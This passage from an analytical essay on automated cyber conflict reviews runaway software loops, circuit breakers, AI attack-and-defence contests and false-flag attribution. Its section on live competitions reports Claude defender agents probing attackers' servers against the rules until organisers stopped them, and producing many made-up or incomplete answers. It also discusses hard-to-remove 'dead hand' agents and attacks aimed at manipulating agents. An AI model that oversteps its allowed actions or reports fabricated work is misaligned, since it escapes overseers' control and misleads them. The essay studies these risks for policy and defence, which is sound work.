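They acknowledge that splitting a model across distant machines slows it down, but expect engineers to solve most of the problem within a few years. Until then, the design that makes the agent hard to remove also makes it poorly suited to fast exchanges. It would be more likely to prolong a conflict than to accelerate one, because it could keep attacking after both governments had agreed to stop.

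Dubber and Lazar also note that WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms of a few hundred kilobytes each, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. This supports their claim that simple code can do enormous harm. A government worried about runaway software therefore doesn't need to wait for AI agents before it starts preparing.

Dubber and Lazar do not estimate how likely any of this is, and they define catastrophic risk to include events of unknown probability. A dead hand would be dangerous even if it never spread beyond its maker's control, because it would have to infer from silence that its government was gone. Acton warns that officers with delegated nuclear authority might mistake a local communications failure for an attack. An agent waiting abroad could make the same mistake if its government disconnected the country's networks to keep an intruder out.

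## What do runaway interactions between ordinary programs show?

The phrase "flash war" echoes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour, with no news to explain it. There is no public record of two governments' programs attacking each other, so the evidence about runaway loops has to come from markets and other settings where ordinary programs interact. The best-known cases ran at very different speeds.

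| Case | What kept it going | Speed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Sales lowered the price, which drove buyers away | Minutes | Probably a five-second pause |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | One program lost count of its own trades | Nearly 1,500 trades a second | Staff, after 45 minutes |
| Welchia worm, 2003 | Each infected computer looked for others | Days | Network owners, one by one |
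| Amazon Web Services, 2025 | Overloaded systems created more work for themselves | Hours | Engineers |
| Wikipedia's bots, 2001–2010 | Bots undid each other's edits | About a month per round | The volunteers who ran them |

### The flash crash

The main account of the crash is a joint report that the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published in September 2010. The fall started in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index and which traders buy and sell entirely by computer. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote much of the report, whose account draws partly on their own early analysis. Events went roughly as follows:

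1. At 2:32 pm New York time, the fund company Waddell & Reed set a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They rarely hold much for long, so they soon began to sell as well, often to one another. In 14 seconds, from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.
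3. The rising volume made Waddell & Reed's program sell faster, while other buyers withdrew. By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level that morning.
4. At that moment a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

The E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, most of it in the last three and a half. The pause did not apply to individual shares, and some of their prices swung wildly after it. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, recount that shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at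 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

Waddell & Reed's selling rule shows how a feedback loop can form without anyone intending it. Each contract the program sold added to the volume, and higher volume made it sell more. If each contract sold led to *n* trades within the minute, counting the sale itself, the program would sell an extra 0.09 × *n* contracts in the next minute for each contract sold. This is the response gain from the earlier model of cyber exchanges, and it exceeds one only if *n* is above 11. Ordinary buyers keep what they buy, so *n* stays near one and the effect dies out almost at once. High-frequency firms that pass the same contracts around could push *n* much higher, though the public accounts do not show whether it ever passed 11. Falling prices created a second loop, because each fall drove away buyers and the next sale then moved the price further.

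On 6 May the company sold the contracts in about 20 minutes. According to the joint report, it had once taken more than five hours to sell as many, trading partly by hand and partly through programs that also took account of price and time.

### Who caused it?

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts on offer at each price ahead of slower firms. In 2015 the US authorities also blamed Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader who worked alone. In a practice called spoofing, Sarao used software to place large sell orders so that other traders would expect prices to fall, and kept moving the orders so that they would not be filled.

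Sarao settled the civil case the following year. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders on the day of the crash. For two hours, his main spoofing program had accounted for 20 to 29 per cent of all visible sell orders. But he turned it off at 2:40, a minute or two before the steepest part of the fall, though he kept placing smaller spoof orders by hand until 2:45.

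Aldrich and colleagues examined every order to the millisecond and found little or no relationship between orders so far from the market price and later price movements. They think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and find the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data. Sarao's admission is weak evidence against this, because he made it as part of a settlement that also barred him from publicly denying the findings. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) states only that the bogus trades "may have contributed" to the sell-off.

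In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen point to a different weakness. Some traders make money by buying a share or contract where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive, which keeps prices on different exchanges in line. When these traders stopped, a large seller on one exchange could reach only the buyers there. Menkveld and Yueshen add in INSEAD Knowledge that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash, though they call the evidence suggestive.

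Heavy automated trading does not usually end in a crash. Aldrich and colleagues compared 6 May 2010 with 9 August 2011, when the CME handled a record number of messages and traders were equally nervous, but prices did not collapse. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* points out that firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble.

### Knight Capital's faulty program

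Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a botched update. A technician copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it on.

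The function should have stopped trading once it had bought or sold enough shares for each customer. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count and had not retested the rest of the function, so the server made four million trades while trying to fill 212 small orders.

Only one system failed in this case. Other firms took the opposite side of the trades, but the program did not respond to what they did. It kept going because it no longer received the information that should have stopped it. The case is therefore of little use for understanding how two response loops interact, but it shows a good deal about the people who are supposed to step in.

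Knight's staff were on the loop throughout and had several chances to intervene. Starting at 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the disused function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could stop orders. While trying to fix the problem, engineers made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so orders set off the old function on those servers as well. Knight had no clear instructions on when to disconnect from the market.

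The SEC had adopted a rule in November 2010 requiring brokers to have automatic controls on erroneous orders and on their total exposure. Knight had assessed itself and concluded that it complied. After the trading error, Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule, and had to hire a consultant to review its controls. The losses had brought it close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and in 2013 it merged with another trading firm.

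### A worm that removed another worm

Welchia is closer to an automated cyber response, because it changed other people's computers without permission. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A week later Welchia began entering computers through the same flaw. Whoever wrote it apparently meant to help. It deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine.

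Welchia searched for more computers by sending out test messages, and it sent so many that it clogged networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps, and in September it interrupted the State Department's visa checks.

Welchia's loop came from its own reproduction, because every computer it cleaned became another source of traffic. Blaster did not react to it. Welchia spread around the world in days and nobody could recall it, so network owners had to filter its messages and patch their own machines. Copies still running in 2004 deleted themselves because the worm's author had included an expiry date. That year Microsoft issued a Windows XP update that turned on the built-in firewall by default, which made such worms much less effective.

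### Two copies of the same program at Amazon

In October 2025, two copies of the same program at Amazon Web Services (AWS) caused an outage by undoing each other's work. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*, the program updated the address records that customers' software uses to find DynamoDB, an AWS database, following plans written by another program. AWS ran three copies in separate locations and kept them independent so that if one failed, the others would keep running.

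Late on 19 October one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached the main address, a newer plan was in place, and it replaced that plan with its older one. A second copy had just finished installing the newest plan and was deleting outdated ones. It deleted the plan the slow copy had installed, which left the main address blank. Both copies had followed their rules. None of the three could then install another plan, so people had to repair the records by hand.

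The engineers found the fault in 50 minutes and restored the records in a little over two and a half hours. By then, the system that manages AWS's servers was also in trouble because it had to renew contact with a huge number of them. Many renewals expired before it could finish, which added more work to its queue. Hours later, automatic health checks began to fail on healthy equipment. AWS's software took that equipment out of service and put it back when the next check succeeded. The constant switching overloaded the health checks, and the software then withdrew even more capacity. This runaway loop ended when engineers turned off the automatic withdrawals at 9:36 am, nearly three hours after AWS's monitoring detected the problem. AWS dates the end of the outage to 2:20 pm, more than 14 hours after it began, but did not finish restoring some customers' databases until 4:05 the next morning.

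AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could correct the flaw. It also announced a limit on how much capacity the health checks could remove, which resembles the cap on replies in the response-gain model.

### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

Wikipedia's volunteers use bots, programs that make routine edits such as repairing links. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2017), Tsvetkova and colleagues counted how often bots undid one another's edits in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. On the English edition, each bot undid other bots' edits 105 times on average over the decade, while each person undid other people's edits three times on average. Some of the bots' disputes lasted for years. About a month typically passed between one reversal and the next, partly because bots work through articles in turn and Wikipedia limits how fast they may edit.

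Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, replicated the work and examined what the bots had been doing. Real conflicts were rare, and most of the reversals were ordinary maintenance. For instance, if editors rename an article, a bot redirects old links to the new title. If they later change the name back, another bot redirects the links again, which looks like a fight in the log even though both bots worked as intended.

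Geiger and Halfaker are more convincing, because counting reversals does not show whether bots are fighting or making corrections. Software that monitored a cyber exchange by counting actions and replies could confuse the two in the same way. Even the real bot fights did not escalate, since each edit was about as large as the one before. Operators could turn off their own bots, and Wikipedia's administrators could block them. In 2013 a central database took over the links between language editions, which ended much of the bot work that had produced the reversals.

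### Do market circuit breakers work?

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. The CME's five-second pause was meant to keep stop-loss orders from triggering one another. Many investors leave these orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that during the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade. That gave buyers a chance to come back before the next sale.

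The United States also had a market-wide breaker, introduced after the crash of October 1987, but it required a fall of 10 per cent and did not trigger on 6 May. Regulators later lowered the threshold to 7 per cent. Within weeks of the flash crash they also introduced pauses for individual shares, which moving price limits replaced from 2013. A share cannot trade outside its limits, and if it stays at one of them for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

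The timing of the recovery on 6 May is the best-known evidence for circuit breakers. According to the joint report, Waddell & Reed's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the price began to rise while the original selling continued. Kirilenko and colleagues want exchanges to use short pauses more often. An official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

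But Aldrich and colleagues noticed another change at almost the same time. Reports of trades in a large fund that follows the S&P 500 had been reaching the market later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the late reports began to be labeled as delayed. Traders may have returned because they could now tell which prices were out of date. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary and allow that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient. Because the two changes came so close together, we cannot separate their effects by studying a single crash.

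Trading halts have since had mixed results. On 24 August 2015 US exchanges halted individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds that held the halted shares. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January prices hit the second threshold within minutes of the pause ending, and the authorities suspended the scheme that night. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before the market closed. The US breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, and the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group (2021) found that it had worked as intended, without a similar rush to sell. The group consisted largely of exchanges and trading firms, which were assessing their own safeguard.

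Pauses therefore seem most useful when prices are falling because programs are reacting to one another, and less useful when investors have a good reason to sell, as they did when the pandemic began.

### How far does the comparison with states hold?

A runaway loop is much less dangerous in a market than between two hostile governments. Every E-mini order goes through one exchange, which can stop all of them at once, and the firms have agreed to its rules in advance. Hostile governments have no such authority over them, as Scharre warned. Markets can also cancel some mistaken trades, but the damage can't be cancelled when a power station has been disabled. Even in markets this remedy is limited, and Knight got relief on only six of the 154 stocks it had traded by mistake.

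Markets also have traders who profit from restoring order, because they can cheaply buy shares that have fallen for no reason. In the simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the risk of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders to slower ones who judge what shares are worth. An official who asks whether a supposed attack makes sense might similarly steady a cyber confrontation, but only if there is enough time to ask before the software responds.

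The investigators of the flash crash had timestamps for every order and the legal power to identify the accounts behind them, yet experts still disagree about the cause. After an automated cyber exchange, each government would hold only its own logs and would have reasons not to share them. Leaders could be deciding whether to retaliate long before anyone had worked out what happened. The AWS outage suggests that reconstructing events would be slow even in favourable conditions. Amazon owned all the machines and faced no enemy, but still needed 50 minutes to find the first fault.

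A trade, however, is far easier to repeat than a cyberattack. During the flash crash, high-frequency firms could pass the same contracts back and forth thousands of times because the exchange had connected them for that purpose and one sale did not make the next any harder. Each tailored cyberattack may use up an opening that took months to prepare, so two governments could hardly attack each other at that speed.

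That obstacle matters less when one method works against many targets. Welchia needed no fresh preparation for each computer, because they all had the same flaw. If an automated exchange of attacks between states ran away at roughly market speed, it would therefore more likely consist of worms or floods of traffic than of carefully prepared attacks on individual power stations. These crude methods are also the most likely to affect bystanders, as happened to Air Canada's passengers in 2003.

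## What has happened when machines attacked and defended against each other?

The fullest record of programs deliberately attacking one another comes from the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, seven computer systems hacked each other without human help. According to Lunge Technology's archive, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the final ran for 96 rounds in a little over nine hours. Researchers have since staged similar contests between language models, and AI teams have begun to defend networks in live competitions.

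### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Every system ran copies of the same small network services, which the organisers had written for the contest with flaws hidden inside. A system could break into its six rivals' copies, repair its own, or do nothing. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring they designed. For each service in each round, the organisers multiplied three numbers:

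- Availability ran from 0 to 1, and fell if a repair made the service slower or broke some of its functions.
- Security was 2 if no rival broke into the service that round, and 1 if any did.
- Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six rivals that the system had broken into.

The published scores multiply the result by 100, so an untouched service earned 200 points a round and a perfect performance earned 400. Installing a repair took the service offline for a round, and it earned no points for that round. Rivals could also download the repaired version and study it.

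| System | Points | Services it broke into | Services on which rivals broke in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

Mechanical Phish broke into the most services and lost the fewest, but came third. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) attributes this result to the team's decision to repair almost everything at the first opportunity. The team had expected rivals to break into about 70 per cent of the services, but the systems broke into only 20 of 82.

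That mattered because an early repair lost a team 200 points and saved it 100 for each later round in which a rival would otherwise have broken in. At a 70 per cent chance of attack, a repair broke even if the attacks would have lasted about three rounds. At 24 per cent (20 out of 82), they would have had to last more than eight. Those figures assume that the repair worked perfectly, and Mechanical Phish had to withdraw 17 of its 78 repairs. Team Shellphish calculated that the system would have come second if it had never repaired anything, and first if it had repaired each service only after attacking it.

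A system that did nothing would have come third. Team Shellphish estimated that the idle system would have scored 255,678, and fuzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, estimated 258,500. Both estimates assume that any attack that worked against any competitor would also have worked against the idle system.

#### How Mayhem won

Mayhem, from the company ForAllSecure, won even though it was out of action for much of the second half. It captured its last flag (proof of a break-in) in round 49. According to fuzyll's round-by-round figures, it was about 11,700 points ahead of the hypothetical system that did nothing by round 29, and gained almost nothing on it afterwards. Mayhem's early lead survived because being idle lowered a system's score so little.

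Mayhem gained its lead by finding flaws quickly and repairing them selectively. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, describes how it searched for flaws both by feeding a program varied inputs until it crashed and by working out mathematically which inputs would reach a given part of the code. It then weighed the drawbacks of each repair against the threat. If a repair slowed a service by more than 5 per cent, Mayhem might keep the flawed original unless it detected a likely attack, and it repaired only ten services in total.

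Days later Mayhem played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last of 15, though Brumley says it was ahead of some of them for two of the three days.

#### Tricks, and damage the systems did to themselves

Attacks gave information away, because a victim could find the attack in its network traffic and copy it. Repairs also gave information away, so some teams put traps in theirs. One team added an obvious flaw that looked exploitable on ordinary machines but could not be reached on the contest's hardware, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Other teams hid back doors in their repaired services in case rivals installed those services, but no rival did.

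Some of the worst damage was self-inflicted. After Mechanical Phish repaired one service in round 39, the measured performance of all its other repaired services fell sharply. Its rules treated slowness as a sign of a bad repair, so it withdrew all of those repairs. Its score dropped from 2,792 points in that round to 1,048 in the next, and took four rounds to recover.

#### Why nothing escalated

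DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page describes the network as purpose-built and air-gapped, with no connection to any other network, so an attack could not reach anyone outside the contest. The systems could not reach each other directly either. They submitted attacks and repairs to DARPA, which ran them on its own schedule. Each system could attack a given rival's service at most ten times a round, and under the official scoring a break-in made the victim lose no more than half its points for that service.

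Attacks carried no penalty, so the players also had no reason to hold back. Team Shellphish chose a "Total War" approach and attacked as early and as often as it could. A reply can be larger than the provocation only if the replying side had been holding something back. We therefore cannot use the contest to estimate the response gain of a system whose operators would rather avoid conflict.

One team got around the limit on damage. After scoring, its attacks put the victim's computer into an endless loop, which could slow unrelated services on the same machine. Price and colleagues had capped the number of attacks to try to prevent this kind of disruption. They did not measure whether the loops affected any team's score.

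### The AI Cyber Challenge

In DARPA's second contest, which ran from 2023 to 2025, the seven finalists did not attack each other. *SoK* (2026), a study of the results, describes the task as building fully autonomous systems that use language models to find and repair flaws in real open-source software. Trail of Bits (2025), the runner-up, says the scoring rewarded finding a flaw, proving that it existed and repairing it correctly, with credit for speed and accuracy.

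Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize in August 2025. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the finalists together found 54 of the organisers' 70 planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

This kind of automation is the least likely to provoke anyone, because it changes only the defender's own software. It could also slow an exchange of attacks by closing openings the other side had spent months preparing. But 45 minutes is far too slow to stop an attack already under way, and the finalists left 27 of the planted flaws unrepaired.

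### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

Academic researchers mostly train automated attackers and defenders in simulators. One of the best known is CybORG, which Australian defence researchers developed. A defence research partnership of the Five Eyes countries has used it to run a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges.

The simulator keeps a list of the computers on an imaginary network, the services they run and who controls each computer. Neither side sees the whole list. At each step the attacker can scan for machines, exploit one, gain fuller control of it or disrupt what it does. The defender can look for signs of intrusion, investigate a machine, remove malware, set up decoys or restore a machine from a clean copy. Both learn by trial and error which moves earn the highest total reward, a method called reinforcement learning.

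In the second CAGE challenge, the defender lost 0.1 points for each step in which the attacker fully controlled an ordinary computer, 1 point for a server and 10 points if the attacker disrupted the most important server. It also lost 1 point each time it restored a machine. How readily the trained software restores machines depends on these penalties. If an intruder would otherwise hold a server for 30 steps, restoring it avoids a loss of 30 points for a penalty of 1. A defender with no time to investigate should then restore the server whenever the estimated chance of an intrusion is above about 3 per cent. Microsoft, by contrast, wants its Defender software to be right 99 per cent of the time when it contains a machine.

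In the early challenges, the attacker followed a script, so only the defender could learn. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) reverses this in the fourth CAGE environment by training an attacker against a strong, already trained defender. A language model sets the attacker's goal every 20 steps, and a second program learns to choose the individual moves.

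Much of this may not carry over to real networks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) argue that the agents' moves are too abstract to transfer. "Exploit this machine" is one move in a simulator, but on a real network it may take dozens of commands, any of which can fail. They add that the simulated networks have tens of machines at most. Several of these researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops rival agents based on language models, but their objection is fair. General lessons, such as which machines to protect first, probably transfer better than the trained software.

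The CAGE challenges also leave out retaliation, because the defender can act only within its own network and the attacker has no assets to lose.

### Contests between language models

Language-model agents can type real commands on real machines, which removes the simulators' main weakness. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between teams that all used Claude Sonnet 4. On each team, one agent defended a flawed machine while another attacked the opponent's identical machine. The defenders started with full control of their machine, while the attackers had only their target's internet address.

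With two teams in each match, there were 46 results:

| Outcome | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got in | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender did so and kept the service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence looks almost twice as easy as attack if the defender doesn't have to keep the service running. When that is required, Balassone and colleagues find no significant difference, which they see as evidence against the view that AI favours attackers. But with only 46 results, they could easily have missed a real gap of 15 percentage points in either direction.

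Twelve matches were draws, and only three of the 11 wins came from capturing flags. The other eight went to the team whose service had fewer interruptions. Since the attackers had instructions not to knock services out, the defenders probably caused most of these interruptions themselves. Draws were also the most common result in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which set Alias Robotics' own model against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 20-minute matches.

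Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used larger networks and newer models. Their attacking agent achieved between 41 and 100 per cent of its goals when unopposed, depending on the network, and between 0 and 55 per cent against AI defenders. In one military-grade exercise, the attacker took all 16 machines when unopposed but none when a defender was present.

On a simulated company network, a smaller defending model spotted the intruder ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model. But the smaller model failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out of its own systems, so the attacker still took 11 of 13 machines, as many as it had with no defender.

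These figures call for some caution because the same agent can do well in one run and badly in the next. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports a study that repeated the same attack 100 times per agent. Success rates ranged from 25 to 85 per cent depending on the model, and the survey concludes that comparisons based on single runs are unreliable.

### AI defenders in live competitions

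In America's collegiate cyber defence competitions, student teams keep a company's network running while experienced hackers attack it. Anthropic has entered teams of its Claude models. Anthropic reports that Claude came sixth of nine in the western regional final of March 2025. A year later, a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents came fifth of nine in the same event. At the national final in April 2026, up to 32 agents working with little human help came seventh of 11, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). The two hackers assigned to attack them also used AI agents, but gave them narrow tasks and watched for mistakes.

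AI has done better in puzzle contests, though people were still ahead in a large one this summer. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in that contest used AI agents.

The regional final in March 2026 produced the nearest thing on public record to an AI defender hitting back. Qweary (2026), in *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*, describes the event from the attackers' side. Qweary had built a swarm of Claude agents for the attack, so Claude was working for both sides. The story runs as follows:

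1. The AI defenders printed a letter to the attackers, boasting that they never slept and had found the server controlling the attack.
2. The attackers replied that it was the wrong server, and suggested that the defenders take a closer look at their own services and files.
3. Another attacker knocked out the defenders' router. When it came back, the AI team began restoring its services but then shut some down again, apparently because it now believed that they were compromised. Recovery took a long time.
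4. The AI team started scanning and probing the attackers' real control servers, which the rules forbade. The organisers stepped in.

This is one participant's account, and no second source seems to confirm that the rules were broken. Probing a server is also much milder than disabling it. Still, nobody appears to have told the agents to go after the attackers, and the agents stopped because a referee intervened.

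The third step shows how a message alone can make automated defenders harm themselves. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a separate contest that tested attacks of this sort, aimed at the agents instead of their networks. In it, 22 attacking programs and 21 defending ones met in more than 9,000 battles on each of two days in April. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a remedy for overreaction, in which a cautious agent challenges the agent proposing to act and a person can settle serious disagreements. Its false-alarm rate was 1.8 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent or more for earlier methods. But they tested it on a fixed dataset, not against a live opponent who could change tactics.

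### When one side has many agents

The Claude teams had dozens of agents, and the US Army is building teams of agents too. Many agents can produce a lot of work, but that doesn't make the work reliable. Qweary believes that at the regional final in March 2026, the AI team answered more of the organisers' business tasks than all the student teams combined. The organisers judged more than half of its answers to be nonsensical, made up or incomplete. A person overseeing a defensive team like that could spend much of their time weeding out bad reports.

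Agents can also mislead each other. Zhang and colleagues warn that several agents working from ambiguous or manipulated evidence may reinforce one another's mistaken idea of a threat. If a second agent takes its cue from the first, requiring both to agree before either acts would add very little protection.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried both a single defender with control of every machine and a separate agent on each machine, with no coordination between the agents. A single agent can apply the same rules everywhere, but one mistake by it could affect the whole network.

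### The experiment that is missing

No public experiment appears to have let two automated defenders retaliate against each other where real losses were possible and third parties could be harmed. The matches run by Balassone and colleagues come closest, since each side attacked and defended at once. But their attackers had orders to attack from the first minute, so none of their attacks were retaliation. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret.

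A useful test would need several things that the existing contests lack:

- Peace has to pay. Both sides should earn most by keeping their services running, with hitting back allowed but never required.
- The first incident should be ambiguous, such as a fault that looks like an attack, so that a side can start a fight by mistake.
- Attacks should pass through machines that belong to other players, who have users of their own and can also respond.
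- The two sides should build their software separately and in secret, as rival militaries would.
- The organisers should measure every action on one scale, such as minutes of lost service, so that they can calculate the response gain.
- Some runs should require a person's approval for each reply, some should let a person stop it, and some should leave people out.

All of this could run on an isolated network, with prize money for the teams. The test would need many repetitions. If one exchange in a hundred went out of control, the organisers would need about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once. Those runs need not be expensive, as the seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge together spent only $359,000 on computing and language models in the final round. The results would show how the software behaves under the rules its makers gave it, but not how frightened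 leaders would set those rules in a real crisis. Wargames with human players try to study something closer to that question.

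## Could a third party trigger an automated response by posing as someone else?

The easiest way to make a defence program act against the wrong party is to forge the sender's address. Data crosses the internet in packets, each carrying the addresses of its sender and its recipient. The sending computer fills in both, and most equipment along the route checks only the recipient's. An attacker can therefore send hostile traffic under somebody else's address, and a program that blocks the source address of every attack will block an innocent party. If the address belongs to a service the defender needs, such as its payment processor, the program cuts the defender off from that service.

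TCP, which carries most email and much web traffic, makes it harder to use a forged address. Before a connection opens, each side must acknowledge a number that the other has just chosen. The reply goes to the forged address, so the forger never sees the number and normally can't complete the connection. A defender can therefore avoid responding to most forged addresses by blocking an address only after it has completed a connection, though this doesn't help against floods of one-way traffic. Internet providers can also discard packets that leave a customer's network under an address the customer doesn't hold. The BCP 38 standard has recommended this since 2000, but some providers still don't do it, partly because it mainly benefits other networks. For email, SPF, DKIM and DMARC help the receiving server check whether a message came from the domain it names.

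These checks verify a machine or a domain, but not the person controlling it. An attacker who takes over a computer in another country can connect from its real address and pass all of them, which is why Snowden objected to letting MonsterMind retaliate. In a false flag operation, the attacker poses as someone else. Tim Maurer pointed out in an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017) that the victim's retaliation would then hit whoever the attacker was pretending to be.

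### Solar Sunrise, 1998

In February 1998 intruders broke into at least 11 US Defense Department systems through a known flaw in the Solaris operating system. The United States was then sending about 2,000 marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf because Iraq had closed certain sites to weapons inspectors. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2023) show that suspicion fell on Iraq because some of the traffic came through Emirnet, a provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few internet gateways into Iraq, and because the intruders had reached logistics systems that the military needed for the deployment. According to The Register, John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, and other officials became convinced that this was a sophisticated Iraqi attack.

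It took three weeks to find the culprits. The intruders had passed through a chain of machines, some of them at universities, and investigators had to get records from the owners. Harvard handed over its logs on 13 February. The owner of another machine agreed to stop it from trimming its old logs. The investigators eventually identified two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and an older Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenenbaum, who had been guiding them. (Acton's account of the case also places a culprit in Canada.)

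The route and the timing were enough to mislead experienced officials, even though nobody seems to have tried to frame Iraq. A program that struck back at the suspicious foreign address would have hit an internet provider in a friendly country.

### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

On 9 February 2018 malware wiped data from thousands of computers supporting the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. This time the attackers had planted clues. Cisco Talos, a security research group, listed resemblances to several known hacking groups:

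- A file name and the method of wiping large files resembled those of Lazarus, a North Korean group.
- One component shared 18.5 per cent of its code with a Chinese group's tool, but that tool was based on a program anyone can download.
- A function for generating encryption keys had previously appeared only in the malware of a second Chinese group.
- The malware spread in some of the same ways as NotPetya, the Russian worm of the previous year.

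The cleverest clue was in the Rich header, a record that Microsoft's programming tools add to the software they build. It lists the tools used and how many components each produced. The security company Kaspersky has a system that looks for similarities between pieces of malware. According to a statement quoted by Security Affairs, the system found a "100% match" with Lazarus and no overlap with any other known file. But what Kaspersky's researchers found at an affected site in South Korea did not fit Lazarus, so they checked the match by hand.

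According to Securelist, the company's research blog, the forged header listed tools from Visual Studio 6, a product of the late 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist then, and its start-up code could only have come from the 2010 version of Visual Studio. Somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus program. The researchers also found a second copy of the malware, apparently built in a hurry less than two hours after the attack on Pyeongchang's hotels. It had a genuine header, probably because the attackers forgot to fake it.

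Kaspersky's researchers had noticed the match on 13 February but blamed no one, because it seemed too good to be true. Their findings were public by 9 March, when ITWeb published *Cybersecurity firm analyses Olympic Games malware* (2018). By then, US officials had anonymously blamed Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018) reported this 16 days after the attack and added that the GRU had used North Korean internet addresses.

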